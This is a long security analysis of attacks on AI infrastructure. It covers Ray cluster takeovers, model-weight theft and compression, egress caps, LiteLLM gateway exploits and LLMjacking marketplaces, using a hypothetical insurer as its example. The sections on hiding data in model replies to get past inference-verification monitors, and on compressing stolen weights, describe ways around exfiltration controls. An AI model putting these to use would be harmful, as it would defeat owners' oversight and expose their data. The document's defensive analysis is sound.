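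The value of the computing power is easier to interpret. One compromised cluster had more than a thousand machines, which would cost over $3 million a year to rent on demand (a caption elsewhere gives $4 million). At that list price, 60% of the cluster would cost about $35,000 for one week. These figures are not measured losses. A company with a discount would pay less, and the attackers' earnings would also differ because mining income depends on the price of the currency.

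### What the attackers took and what they could have taken

Lumelsky and Elbaz report that the attackers stole credentials for a MySQL database from a job's settings. The credentials gave full control of the database, which supported a working application. The researchers don't report whether anyone used them to copy customer records.

The researchers are more careful about model files, writing that some compromised machines held companies' own models and that attackers "could steal them". One server also had access to a 240 GB archive of source code, models and datasets on a shared network drive, apparently several years of a company's work. According to a caption, the archive would expand to petabytes. That is hard to believe, because even one petabyte would require more than 4,000-fold compression, and model weights compress poorly.

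Wiz later summarised the campaign in its threat database, and the distinction disappeared.

| Material | Lumelsky and Elbaz | Wiz's summary |
|---|---|---|
| MySQL credentials | Exfiltrated | Exfiltrated |
| Cloud credentials and tokens | Present on compromised machines | Exfiltrated |
| Source code | Within the attackers' reach | Exfiltrated |
| Model files | Within the attackers' reach | Exfiltrated |
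| Datasets | In the archive that a compromised server could read | Exfiltrated |

Wiz may have had other evidence, but it mentions none in its summary. Citing ShadowRay 2.0 as a known theft of AI models therefore goes beyond what Oligo reported.

A company whose Ray cluster was taken over should assume that its models may have leaked unless its network records show otherwise. The attackers could read the files, had exfiltration tools and kept at least one connection open for 22 hours, long enough to copy a large file if the connection was fast.

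### Is an open job interface a vulnerability?

Anyscale set out its position in *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023), published two days after the public record appeared. The company argued that Ray is meant to run code on request. Anyone who can reach the dashboard is already allowed to run code, so an attack through it gives them no new power. On this view, the security boundary is the network around the cluster, and operators are responsible for keeping strangers out of that network. Anyscale also feared that a built-in login would give operators a false sense of security, but it promised to add one in a future release as an extra layer.

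Anyscale is right that nobody can remove this "flaw" in the usual way, because Ray would be useless if it refused to run code. But its argument holds only if everyone who can reach the dashboard has permission to use it, which is false once an operator exposes the cluster to the internet. The real disagreement is about whether Ray should protect operators from this mistake.

Oligo's strongest evidence shows that the mistake was easy to make. It found that widely copied deployment templates and an official guide for running Ray on Kubernetes (a system that manages containers) set the dashboard to accept connections on every network interface. This setting alone doesn't put a cluster on the internet, but it may leave a firewall as the only barrier. The industry experts Oligo consulted didn't know that the dashboard accepted jobs.

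The mistake could also give an attacker access beyond the Ray cluster. Bishop Fox noted that on Amazon's cloud, Ray's machines had full rights by default over the account's virtual machines and file storage. Its testers obtained the credentials for these rights through a second Ray flaw, since fixed, and used them to take control of another machine. Code submitted as a job could have obtained the same credentials from Amazon's metadata service.

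Neil Carpenter of Orca Security, quoted in eSecurity Planet's *ShadowRay Vulnerability*, suggested that Ray could at least default to blocking connections from outside its own part of the network. Anyscale doesn't address this in its argument. If the network is the security boundary, Ray could start with that boundary in place and let operators open it deliberately.

The fear that a login would create false security is reasonable but a weak reason to have none. Operators who had already isolated their clusters would have lost little by adding a login, and those who had exposed a cluster by accident had no other protection. In both campaigns the attackers submitted jobs without a credential, so a working login would have rejected even their first test.

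A later vulnerability exposed Ray to attack even inside a trusted network. Writing for Anyscale, Saglam (2026) explains in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* how a malicious web page could send commands to Ray on a developer's laptop. Ray tried to reject requests from browsers by checking how each request identified its sender, but in Firefox and Safari a page could change that label. The attacker also had to trick the browser into treating the malicious site and the local Ray server as the same site. The developer only had to visit the page or see a malicious advertisement. The Ray server did not need to be reachable from the internet, because the browser was already inside the trusted network.

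Ray 2.52.0 fixed this flaw in November 2025, and CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 17 August 2026. Saglam notes that a login would have stopped the attack, because the page could not read or guess the secret. A missing login is also a risk inside a company. If an intruder took over Tidewell's Langflow server, and that server could connect to a Ray cluster without a login, the intruder could run code on the cluster too.

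The official records do not settle the argument. *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023), in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), marks the flaw as disputed, which means the CVE Program takes neither side. In November 2025 the security company VulnCheck registered a separate vulnerability because Ray's new login was off by default. VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration* scores it 9.3 out of 10. VulnCheck withdrew the CVE number six days later at the request of MITRE, which helps run the CVE Program. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-34351*, the report did not identify a valid vulnerability "based on the vendor's product security model", and it conflicted with the existing record. That ruling was based on Anyscale's own model, so it does not show that the model is sensible.

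The dispute also made the risk harder to notice. Oligo found that many scanners skip disputed vulnerabilities, and in 2024 the OSV database had no entry for this one. OSV now has an entry, *CVE-2023-48022*, marked as disputed. Its description, like NVD's, lists only versions 2.6.3 and 2.8.0, although Lumelsky and Elbaz saw attackers use the same interface in up-to-date releases. A clean scan therefore doesn't show that a Ray cluster is safe.

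Given the evidence from the two campaigns, the critics have the stronger argument about the default, and Anyscale now accepts much of it. Anyscale is also right that operators must still isolate their clusters, because of how the new login works.

### How Ray's login became the default

Ray 2.52.0, released on 26 November 2025, 27 months after Bishop Fox's report, introduced a login that uses a token, a secret shared by every machine and user of the cluster. *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025) announced the login as "opt-out", meaning on unless an operator turned it off. It was off by default, and in August 2026 Saglam described it as opt-in. Ray's documentation from November 2026 describes two later changes.

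| Ray version | Token login |
|---|---|
| Before 2.52.0 | Not available |
| From 2.52.0 | Available, but off unless the operator turns it on |
| From 2.59 | On by default when a script starts a new cluster on one machine; when an operator starts the main machine by command, on only if a token already exists |
| From 2.61 | On by default for every cluster, including those with many machines |

Tidewell's cluster has twelve machines, so on version 2.59 its administrator would still have to make sure that the login was on. If no token exists, that version prints a warning and starts the cluster without a login. From 2.61, according to Ray's development documentation, the start command fails until someone creates a token. Operators can still disable the login, and the new releases don't protect clusters that stay on an old version.

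The token does not expire, and by default Ray stores it unencrypted in a file. If the connection is not encrypted, anyone who can watch the network traffic can read the token. Every holder gets the same access, so an intruder who finds a copy in a developer's files can submit a job and, as the attackers did in 2025, use the scheduler to reach every machine. Ray's *Security* page describes the login as an addition to network isolation, not a replacement for it.

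Attackers are still finding open clusters a year after the login became available. The Hacker News' *SANSAR Linux Cryptomining Malware Uses Modified NVIDIA Library to Hide GPU Activity* (2026) describes a group that installed miners through an exposed Ray job agent in a campaign reported in November. The attackers altered the NVIDIA library that monitoring tools use to measure GPU activity, so tools other than Ray's own dashboard could also give false readings.

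A reviewer should test more than the dashboard, which uses port 8265 by default. Bishop Fox showed that strangers could also run code through Ray's client interface on port 10001, and mentioned another researcher's report of a similar problem on port 52365. After the first campaign, Anyscale released a tool that lists the ports Ray is using and has an outside server try to connect to them. The tool does not check what is listening or whether a login protects it, so a warning does not prove that strangers can run code. It can also miss an open cluster if the company's network forwards a different outside port to Ray, so the reviewer needs to check the forwarding rules too.

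## Judging and limiting the leakage of model files and private data

The attackers who took over Ray clusters could have copied their victims' models, but the harm would have depended on the model. Many companies run one that anyone can download, so a stolen copy would give an attacker little. A reviewer should start by listing what the framework stores or can reach, and ask what an outsider would gain from a copy of each item. The list for Tidewell, the freight insurer, might look like this.

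| Item | What a leak would cost |
|---|---|
| Public base model | Nothing. The thief could have downloaded it. |
| Private adapter or fine-tuned model | A competitor could use what Tidewell learned from twelve years of claims, and the file might reveal fragments of them. |
| Checkpoints (copies saved during training) | Nearly as much as the finished adapter, if saved late in training. |
| System prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) | Usually little, unless someone has put a password or a confidential pricing rule in it. |
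| Training data | A great deal. It contains customers' claims, and nobody can make them secret again. |
| Document index | As much as the documents, because an index usually stores passages of their text. |
| Conversation logs | Possibly the most, because they contain whatever staff typed and whatever the assistant looked up. |

The research organisation RAND (2024) leaves public models out of its study of how to protect model weights because there is no value in guarding particular copies of them. Tidewell must still stop anyone from tampering with its base model, but it doesn't need to spend money on keeping the file secret.

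The list should include every copy. RAND treats extra, less secure copies as a separate route to theft, and a checkpoint forgotten in a developer's folder is a typical example. A thief can also sometimes steal a large file by sending much less data. If Tidewell merged its adapter into the base model, the resulting private file would be large, but a thief could subtract the public base and send only the small difference.

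### Stealing a model and imitating it

Someone who copies a model's weights can run the model as often as their hardware allows, and the owner can't see or stop them. According to RAND, they need only computing power and the model's architecture. RAND estimated in 2024 that the computing power costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words). A thief may be able to work out the architecture from the weights. An adapter also needs its base model, but Tidewell's base model is public.

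The thief can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards, such as refusals of dangerous requests. Filters that run outside the model aren't in the stolen file. An attacker who has the weights can also calculate how each change to a prompt affects the output. A fraudster with Tidewell's adapter could refine a damage report where Tidewell can't see the failed attempts, and submit it only once the model describes the damage as covered.

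An attacker can imitate a model without stealing any file. In *distillation*, someone asks a model many questions through its normal interface and trains another model on the answers. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), three US agencies warned that six China-based companies had distilled Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale. Imitations usually perform much worse than the original, as Brown, Rivera and colleagues note in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026).

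Limiting how much each account may ask and monitoring for unusual patterns of questions help defend against distillation, but encrypting the model file does not. A break-in can make distillation easier, because a thief who copies a gateway's log of questions and answers can train on it without having to question the model. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) includes model outputs among the assets to protect for this reason.

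### Flaws that exposed models and data

Inference servers are an obvious target because they load the model files. In August 2025, Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* described three flaws in Triton, NVIDIA's inference server, that an attacker could combine without logging in. An oversized request produced an error message containing the name of a private area of memory. Triton also lets users share memory with the server to speed up large requests, and it didn't check whether the area a user named belonged to that user. An attacker could therefore name the private area and read and change its contents, which Wiz says could lead to full control of the server.

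Wiz lists model theft as a possible result of this chain, but such theft was not publicly demonstrated. Wiz did not publish the final steps to running code, and it reports no attacks or stolen models. Version 25.07 fixed the flaws. A company can't assume it was safe because it served no Python models, since the vulnerable Python backend also supports models that appear to use other backends.

Wiz used an older flaw in Ollama, CVE-2024-37032, to read files and run code remotely on an Ollama server. Either could expose a private model, but Wiz reports no theft by attackers. Ollama can download models from a registry that anyone can set up. Wiz's *Probllama* explains that the server used a file location supplied by the registry without checking it, so a malicious registry could make the server overwrite other files. With a second step, an attacker could make the server send out any file they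 chose. Ollama released a fix, version 0.1.34, three days after Wiz reported the flaw in May 2024.

Exposed Ollama servers were still unsafe after that flaw was fixed, because Ollama had no login of its own. Wiz found more than 1,000 servers open to the internet, some with private models. Anyone who can use all of an exposed server's functions may be able to copy its models without exploiting a flaw, since one function sends a model to another registry.

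Two years later, the same function helped leak private data. *Bleeding Llama* (2026), from the data security company Cyera, describes CVE-2026-7482, a flaw in Ollama. An attacker uploads a model file whose stated size is much larger than its real size. When Ollama converts the file, it reads past the end and copies whatever is next in memory into the new model. The attacker then has the server send that model to a registry they control. The stolen memory can contain users' messages, system prompts and provider keys. Cyera counted about 300,000 Ollama servers exposed to the internet but does not report that attackers had used the flaw. A company that cared only about its model files could have dismissed this flaw, even though it exposed some of the most sensitive items in Tidewell's inventory.

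In autumn 2026, attackers reached private models at Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies. Fireworks AI discovered on 6 October that someone was misusing an internal credential, according to the Taiwanese news report *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026). The company first told customers that it had detected no unauthorised access to their models or datasets. On 24 October, attackers entered its development machines through a breach at one of its cloud suppliers. By 10 November, the company had confirmed that intruders had accessed some customers' secrets, datasets and incomplete model weights.

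Fireworks AI's first notice may have been accurate when the company sent it, but a second break-in came later, so a customer who read only the first notice would have been wrong about their exposure a month afterwards. The harm from incomplete weights is also hard to judge. Brown and colleagues assume that part of a model is worth far less than the whole, but RAND warns that a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities in a *mixture-of-experts* model, which uses only some of its parts for each token.

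### RAND's security levels

How much protection a model needs depends on who might try to steal it. RAND interviewed 32 experts from governments, AI companies and the security industry, and set out five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added protection for weights |
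|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic encryption, restricted access and a record of who used the files |
| SL2 | Most professionals looking for easy targets | Weights only on servers, with keys in a key management system |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A few central storage locations, and no direct reading of the weights even by authorised staff |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on all outgoing data, and confidential computing |
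| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network |

The attackers who targeted Wiz's decoys and those in the Ray campaigns mostly looked for easy targets, so SL2 is a sensible minimum for Tidewell's adapter. Tidewell could add individual SL3 measures against dishonest employees. SL5 is for organisations unlike Tidewell. RAND judged it unachievable in 2024, and Thiergart and colleagues want leading AI companies to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029.

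The levels have two limits for a company like Tidewell. RAND designed them for the most advanced models, which can take up a terabyte or more, and some of the measures depend on that size. They also cover only the secrecy of weights, so a supplier that claims SL3 has not shown that it protects conversation logs or that nobody can alter its models.

A strong measure can't make up for a missing one elsewhere. A company with SL4 encryption hardware and an open Ray dashboard has not reached SL4, because an attacker can use the dashboard instead.

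### Storage roles and encryption

The easiest way to protect a stored model is to limit which programs can open it. At Tidewell, the training job needs to write the adapter and the inference server needs to read it. The workflow builder and the gateway need no access to it, because they only send requests to the inference server. If each program has its own storage role, an intruder who takes over Langflow cannot open the adapter directly.

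An administrator can test this by putting a harmless marker file beside the adapter and trying to read it from each machine with that machine's role. Reads from the builder and the gateway should fail. The administrator should then check for indirect routes, such as a Ray job that the builder can submit and whose role can read the adapter.

RAND's SL3 goes further by denying even authorised researchers direct read access to the weights. They work through an interface that runs the model but does not return its weights, and several people must approve each full copy. Anthropic reported in 2025 that it requires two people to authorise access to its model weights. These controls would be a lot of procedure for a small insurer like Tidewell, but it could reasonably ask for a second approval before anyone copies the adapter to a new location.

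Encrypting a stored model file, known as encryption at rest, protects it if someone steals a disk, a backup or the file without its key. It is less useful against a stolen cloud role, because many storage services automatically decrypt files for any role that has permission to use the key. One test is to request the file with a role that can read the storage but cannot use the key. If the request succeeds, the encryption is not adding a separate barrier.

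Encryption at rest also stops protecting a model once it is loaded, because code inside the inference server can read the decrypted weights, just as code inside LiteLLM can read its provider keys. Brown and colleagues start their analysis with an attacker who already has access to the unencrypted weights.

### Confidential computing

*Confidential computing* tries to protect the weights while the model is running. The hardware creates a *trusted execution environment*, whose memory the rest of the machine, including the operating system, cannot read. The owner's key service first requests an *attestation* from the hardware, which is a signed statement of which code the environment has loaded. The service releases the model's decryption key only if that code matches an approved version.

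A protected environment can stop an intruder who controls the host machine or a dishonest administrator at the cloud company, but it may not stop an attacker who breaks into the inference server. If Tidewell put all of vLLM inside the protected environment and a flaw in vLLM let an attacker run code, that code would run alongside the weights.

RAND therefore requires the trusted execution environment to create the key and never release it, run only audited and signed code, and output nothing except the model's response. RAND also expects that popular machine-learning platforms would fail a strict review because they depend on so much other software. An ordinary inference server running in a trusted execution environment may match a vendor's description without meeting these conditions.

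Hardware protections also have gaps. RAND noted in 2024 that confidential computing on GPUs did not protect against physical attacks. Thiergart and colleagues found in March 2026 that commercial products still exclude these attacks from their security guarantees. They add that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on a trusted environment in the machine's main processor to isolate memory and check code. Current products also can't prevent an attacker from combining permitted operations in a way that leaks data.

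RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing is an important next step for model security. For Tidewell, it should come after separate storage roles and a small, well-maintained inference server, because most of the attacks described so far came through the software. If Tidewell buys it, an administrator can test it by making a harmless change to the approved server code and checking that the key service does not release the key.

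### How long a model takes to leave

An attacker who can read a model still has to send it out. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 2 bytes each, is 140 GB and takes about 19 minutes to send at 1 gigabit per second. The 240 GB archive that the Ray attackers could access would take 32 minutes. Few security teams could notice, understand and stop an intrusion that quickly.

A *volume cap* limits how much data may leave in a given period. With a cap of 10 GB a day, the same 140 GB would take 14 days to leave. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) states that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, an attacker cannot have stolen more than 10 GB, whatever method they used. The limit holds even if no detection program recognises the attack.

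But attackers can shrink the file first. RAND advises assuming that each parameter needs only 4 bits, which reduces the model to 35 GB and the time to three and a half days. Brown and colleagues show that thieves may be able to compress the model further, because they don't need it to run quickly, as ordinary users do, and can repair a damaged copy later with more training.

One method for compressing stolen model weights sorts them into groups, replaces each group with the nearest entry in a short list of patterns, then repeats the process on the remaining errors. It compressed a model of 1.5 billion parameters to 1.15 bits per parameter. After retraining on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of the original training data, the model's accuracy on a general knowledge test was only 1.6% lower than the original's. The same training from random weights gave only chance results, so the knowledge came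 from the stolen copy.

Brown and colleagues describe this as 16-fold compression, although going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold. The evidence for larger models is weaker. A 7-billion-parameter version, compressed to 1.52 bits and retrained much less, scored 48.5% on the same test, where guessing gives 25%. The suggestion that a 70-billion-parameter model might shrink 160-fold comes from measuring errors in the compressed weights, not from testing a restored model. A defender should still plan for 16-fold compression, which would reduce the 140 GB model to about 9 GB, small enough to fit within one day's allowance.

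| What the attacker sends | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | Under a cap of 10 GB a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70-billion-parameter model | 140 GB | 19 minutes | 14 days |
| The same model at 4 bits per parameter | 35 GB | 5 minutes | 3.5 days |
| The same model compressed 16-fold | 8.75 GB | 70 seconds | 21 hours |
| A million claims records of 2 KB each | 2 GB | 16 seconds | 5 hours |
| Tidewell's adapter | 200 MB | 2 seconds | 29 minutes |
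| One claims record | 2 KB | Under a second | Under a second |

The last column assumes that the cap limits speed evenly through the day. If it only limits the daily total, anything smaller than 10 GB can leave at full speed. In either case, the cap delays the theft of Tidewell's copy of the base model, which is public, but barely delays the theft of the adapter and the claims, which need more protection.

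### Can a stricter cap work?

RAND's experts argued heatedly about caps on outbound data. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to accommodate, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate use. Both can be right, because how well a cap works depends on how much larger the secret is than the data that has to leave in normal use. Thiergart and colleagues state explicitly that caps depend on this size difference and call for other controls where it is too small.

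A text assistant sends out very little data. If 300 Tidewell employees each ask 20 questions a day and each reply takes up 2 KB, that is 12 MB a day. For SL4, RAND suggests limiting output to about 5% of the model's size per year. For a 140 GB model, this is 7 GB a year or 19 MB a day, enough for all the replies. At that limit, an attacker would need about 15 months to extract the model, even after compressing it 16-fold, but could still extract the adapter in ten days.

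The cap becomes less practical once it allows for compression of the model. RAND recommends assuming that a model's effective size is at most a tenth of its stored size. Tidewell's limit would then be 1.9 MB a day, less than a sixth of what its staff need. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests compressing the replies too, since text usually compresses more easily than weights do. For the most capable models, it proposes sending only very short answers to a weaker model, which then writes the full text. This may suit an AI laboratory with an unusually valuable model, but it would be excessive for Tidewell.

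At least one such laboratory, Anthropic, caps outgoing data. In May 2025, it described these limits as preliminary. They were among more than 100 controls aimed at non-state attackers. This shows that a company can run a commercial service with some kind of cap, but not how well the cap would withstand a determined thief.

A cap also has to cover the total from all machines and accounts. In a RAND example, up to 50 accounts may each take out 1 GB a month. An intruder with all 50 accounts could remove 600 GB a year, more than half of a 1 TB model. To test a cap, an administrator can send random data, which doesn't compress, from several machines at once and through every route, including backups and monitoring. The transfers should stop when their total reaches the cap.

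### Data hidden in ordinary replies

If the only way out is through the model's replies, an attacker who controls the inference server can hide data in them. This is *steganography*, for example choosing between two equally natural words to represent a 0 or a 1. The attacker then collects the replies through ordinary user accounts. Brown and colleagues estimate the time in days as

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

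where M is the model's size and c is the fraction that remains after compression. E is the amount of data each user receives per day, N is the number of accounts the attacker controls, and s is the share of each reply that can carry hidden data. If the defender has a fixed chance p of noticing the attack each day, the attacker succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T.

Suppose the defender has a 5% chance of noticing the transfer each day. An attacker who needs 14 days succeeds 49% of the time, and one who needs 21 hours succeeds 96% of the time. Compression therefore both shortens the transfer and gives the defender fewer chances to notice it. The fixed daily chance is a simplification, because a real security team may miss the same trick every day or catch it on the first.

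A defender can reduce s, the share of each reply that carries hidden data, by checking replies on a separate, trusted server. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes this method. A model normally picks each token partly at random, using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. The trusted server uses the same seed to check whether an honest run would have picked the same tokens. Checking a reply is faster than writing it because the server can process all the tokens at once.

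The two runs don't always match, because of tiny differences in how hardware does arithmetic, and an attacker can still hide some data within those differences. In tests on a model with 30 billion parameters, the method reduced the hidden data to less than 0.5% of what was otherwise possible, with a false-alarm rate of 0.01%. For a 1 TB model and 1,000 GB of traffic a day, Rinberg and colleagues calculate that theft would take more than 200 days instead of about one. (They write "Gb", which usually means gigabits, but the calculation works only with gigabytes.)

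This could protect a small adapter better than a cap can. If the same rate held for Tidewell's 12 MB of daily replies, an attacker could hide at most 60 KB a day in them, and leaking the 200 MB adapter would take about nine years. But 60 KB a day is enough to leak 30 claims records. The method also covers only the replies, so an attacker who can open another connection from the server can bypass it.

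Limiting the volume of outgoing data does not protect the smallest secrets. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that someone can reveal a valuable training method in a short conversation or by letting another person see a screen. A provider key or a customer's record is equally small. A list of permitted destinations can help protect these because it restricts where data may go, regardless of the amount.

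Tidewell can also limit records instead of bytes. The MCP server that looks up claims could return one customer's history at a time and refuse more than a few dozen lookups per employee per day. An intruder in the workflow builder could impersonate many employees, so the server should also limit total lookups. If staff normally make 500 lookups a day, a limit of 1,000 would stretch the theft of 100,000 customers' histories from minutes to more than three months. That limit works only if the MCP server runs separately from the builder and the builder has no database password of its own.

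Tidewell can't leak data it no longer stores. Turning off the gateway's message logs, or deleting them after a week, would remove a second copy of the claims, which the database limits don't protect. The company can also delete old checkpoints once it has tested the finished adapter. If a breach occurs, a *forensic watermark*, a hidden mark in the weights, can help the owner prove that a model found elsewhere is theirs. Brown and colleagues found this method low-overhead and reasonably robust, but it can only identify a stolen copy.

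## Protecting credentials, money and computing power

A limit on outgoing data can't protect provider keys, because the keys are too small. Tidewell, the freight insurer, should therefore assume that an intruder in its gateway will get the keys, and limit what each key can be used to buy. The right limit depends on how a thief would make money from what they stole.

| What a thief takes | How the thief makes money | What the victim loses |
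|---|---|---|
| Provider key | Runs models on the victim's account, or sells that access to others | Money, through the provider's bill |
| Cloud role | Starts new machines or uses the cloud's own model services | Money, through the cloud bill |
| Computing time on existing machines | Mines cryptocurrency, or sells the use of models already running there | Capacity that its own jobs needed |
| Payment account or cryptocurrency wallet | Transfers the funds | The funds themselves, which may belong to customers |

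The longer a thief uses a stolen key or machine, the more its owner pays, so noticing the theft early saves money. But a thief can empty a cryptocurrency wallet with a single transfer, and nobody can reverse a payment on a blockchain.

### From LiteLLM's administrator key to the cloud role

LiteLLM's master key gives its holder administrator rights over the whole gateway. Setting one also turns on the login check. Before version 1.82.0, a gateway started without a master key gave every caller full administrator rights. The setup guide contains an example key, with a comment that operators should replace it before any real use.

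In February 2026, Wiz tried the example admin key from LiteLLM's guide, "sk-1234", on 3,074 gateways exposed to the internet, and it worked on 294 of them (The Hacker News, *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin Key*, 2026). On 191 of those, the operator had set no key, so any key would have worked. The other 103 still used the example key. Setting a long random master key fixes both problems and requires no upgrade.

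Nobody has a current figure. A second scan in August found more than 85,000 gateways, but Wiz thinks most were decoys or test systems. The February scan covered only gateways that anyone on the internet could reach, and it doesn't show how many of the 294 held keys worth stealing.

An administrator can access much more than the gateway's settings. According to The Hacker News (2026), a complete takeover of LiteLLM exposes every provider key, including the encrypted ones in its database. Keys in the configuration file or the process's settings are in plain text.

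Administrator access to LiteLLM can then lead to the cloud account. An administrator can create a pass-through route, which forwards requests to any address, including internal ones such as the metadata service. The gateway makes the request from its own machine and returns the reply, which contains temporary credentials for the gateway's cloud role. Amazon's newer version of the metadata service requires extra headers, partly to block forged requests like this one, but Wiz met the requirement because LiteLLM can forward headers that the caller supplies.

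Wiz demonstrated the route to cloud credentials in its own tests. As of September, The Hacker News knew of no report that anyone had used it against a real company. The role attached to the credentials determines what a thief could access. If Tidewell's gateway calls only OpenAI, Anthropic and the company's own vLLM server, it may not need a cloud role. Any role it does need should permit only the services that the gateway uses.

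LiteLLM has not changed the pass-through feature, because its security model treats administrators as trusted. Its policy also excludes attacks that depend on a setup mistake, such as a missing master key. Anyscale made much the same argument about Ray's open job interface. The argument has the same weakness here, because strangers had administrator access to the 294 gateways.

The disagreement also affects severity scores. CVE-2026-59821 let an administrator run Python code on the server by registering a *guardrail*, a custom check on requests. LiteLLM scored the flaw 2.1 out of 10 because the attacker needs a highly privileged account, while Wiz stressed that the code ran as root inside the container. The low score is reasonable for a gateway with a secret master key. But *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* (Expert Insights, 2026) reports that a stranger could get root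 in a single request if the gateway used the example key and a version before 1.82.0. A reviewer should check the master key before using the score to decide how urgent the upgrade is.

### Attacks on gateways in 2026

Attackers now look for gateways specifically. *AI Agents Are Hunting Exposed AI Gateways for API Keys* (Digital Matters, 2026) describes Amazon's finding that AI agents scan the internet for any exposed gateway that holds API keys.

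Attackers used one tool to try to make gateways send out their own secrets. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to Turn LiteLLM's Connection-Test Into a Key-Exfiltration Channel* reports 2,721 requests to its decoys from 21 addresses between 7 April and 1 June 2026. Nearly all used LiteLLM's function for testing a new model's settings. (The flaw that Wiz's decoys recorded was in a separate LiteLLM test, for MCP servers.) The caller supplies the model's address and can name a stored key to use. The attackers gave their own address and named the master key. A vulnerable gateway looks up the real key, sends it to that address and reports that the test succeeded.

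LiteLLM had fixed a similar flaw, CVE-2024-6587, in 2024 by rejecting requests that supplied an address. The check covered only the outer level of each request, so it missed addresses inside a nested group of settings. Zenity Labs found that an attack using a nested address still worked in LiteLLM 1.82.0 but not in 1.83.14.

The attack works only if the gateway has no master key or uses the example one. The attackers asked for the master key, which on such a gateway is either missing or already public, so these requests would have gained them little beyond a list of open gateways. The greater danger is that attackers could use the same request to ask for a provider key instead. Another 16 requests targeted the metadata service.

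A strong master key did not protect against CVE-2026-42208, because the flaw was in LiteLLM's login check. Versions 1.81.16 through 1.83.6 inserted the key a caller supplied directly into a database query. A caller could therefore read the database without logging in by sending text that the database treated as part of the query, an attack called *SQL injection*.

*CVE-2026-42208* (Clark, 2026) reports that Sysdig recorded the first attempted attack on 26 April, 36 hours after a global GitHub database listed the advisory. LiteLLM had published the advisory on its project page more than five days before the attack, so companies watching that page had more time to respond. The attacker tried to read three tables: the gateway's virtual keys, the provider credentials and the gateway's settings. When a table name failed, the attacker retried it with LiteLLM's exact capitalisation, which suggests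 knowledge of its source code.

The attacker was after credentials, but Clark saw no sign that any stolen keys were used afterwards, and the attempt alone doesn't prove that any were taken. The settings table may have been the most useful of the three tables, since LiteLLM encrypts the provider keys in its database. The settings typically include the master key, which lets anyone who has it use the gateway's models without decrypting anything.

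Microsoft investigated a LiteLLM gateway from which attackers took the keys. Microsoft has high confidence that they entered through the exposed gateway, probably by combining CVE-2026-42271 with CVE-2026-48710. In some configurations, the second flaw lets a caller get past the login check by giving a false name for the site a web request is meant for. The caller can then use the MCP connection test to run commands.

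The attackers first read the settings of the running gateway, which contained provider keys, the master key and the database's address and password. They used the address and password to log in to the database and copy its tables of models and virtual keys, so hosting it on a separate managed service gave no protection. They also prepared the machine for cryptocurrency mining and removed rival miners' scheduled tasks. A gateway mostly forwards requests and needs little hardware, so mining on it probably earned less than its keys could have.

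To stay in control, the attackers added their own login key and marked some files so that ordinary deletion would fail. Their script tried three programs for sending out data, in case one was missing or blocked. A network rule that permits connections only to approved destinations could have stopped all three, but removing one of the programs from the gateway would not have stopped the attackers.

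Microsoft describes two other intrusions in which attackers had the same aims but used different methods. In one, they changed the startup code of RAGFlow, a document-search platform, so that it sent them each provider key a user entered. The changed code suppressed errors, so the settings page worked normally. A company that replaced a stolen key through that page would also have given the attackers the new one. There was no sign of mining in this case.

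On Kestra, a workflow tool, attackers probably bypassed the login and submitted a workflow that ran commands. Kestra's container had access to the control interface of Docker, the software that manages containers on the machine. The attackers used that access to read the settings of every running container, including any passwords and keys stored there. They later saved some of what they collected in Kestra's own data store. An attacker can retrieve data from there through Kestra's normal interface, so restricting outgoing connections may not help. Microsoft gives no figure for losses in any of the three cases and doesn't report that anyone ran up charges with the stolen keys.

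| LiteLLM flaw | What an attacker needs | What the attacker gains | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested variant of CVE-2024-6587 | A gateway with no master key or the example key | Keys from the gateway's settings | Attempts on decoys |
| CVE-2026-42208 | A connection to the gateway | The contents of its database | Attempts, without later use of keys |
| CVE-2026-59821 | The master key | Code execution | Researchers' tests |
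| CVE-2026-59822 | A connection to the gateway | MCP tools configured for open access | Attacks on decoys |
| CVE-2026-42271 with CVE-2026-48710 | A connection to a gateway with a vulnerable configuration | Code execution | Probable entry in the case Microsoft investigated |

An administrator should upgrade both LiteLLM and Starlette, the web library that contains CVE-2026-48710. Upgrading LiteLLM to version 1.84.0 or later fixes CVE-2026-59822. Wiz's decoys recorded attacks on that flaw on 7 July, ten weeks after the fix was released but a day before the CVE record was published. A company that waited for the CVE record before upgrading would still have been vulnerable to those attacks.

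### How thieves sell access to models

*LLMjacking* is the use of someone else's paid or self-hosted models without permission. A thief may run the models for their own purposes or sell cheap access to others.

Cohen and Fogel (2026) trace one such business in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, written for the company Pillar Security. Automated scanners first searched the internet for exposed AI services. A second group of machines then tested those services by trying placeholder keys and checking which models were available and how well they answered. A marketplace offered access to more than 30 providers at 40–60% below their normal prices and accepted PayPal and cryptocurrency.

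On average, the tests came two to eight hours after public scanning. Cohen and Fogel infer that the sellers either ran their own scanners or watched other people's results. The marketplace's administration page displayed the operator's alias, which is more direct evidence of who ran it.

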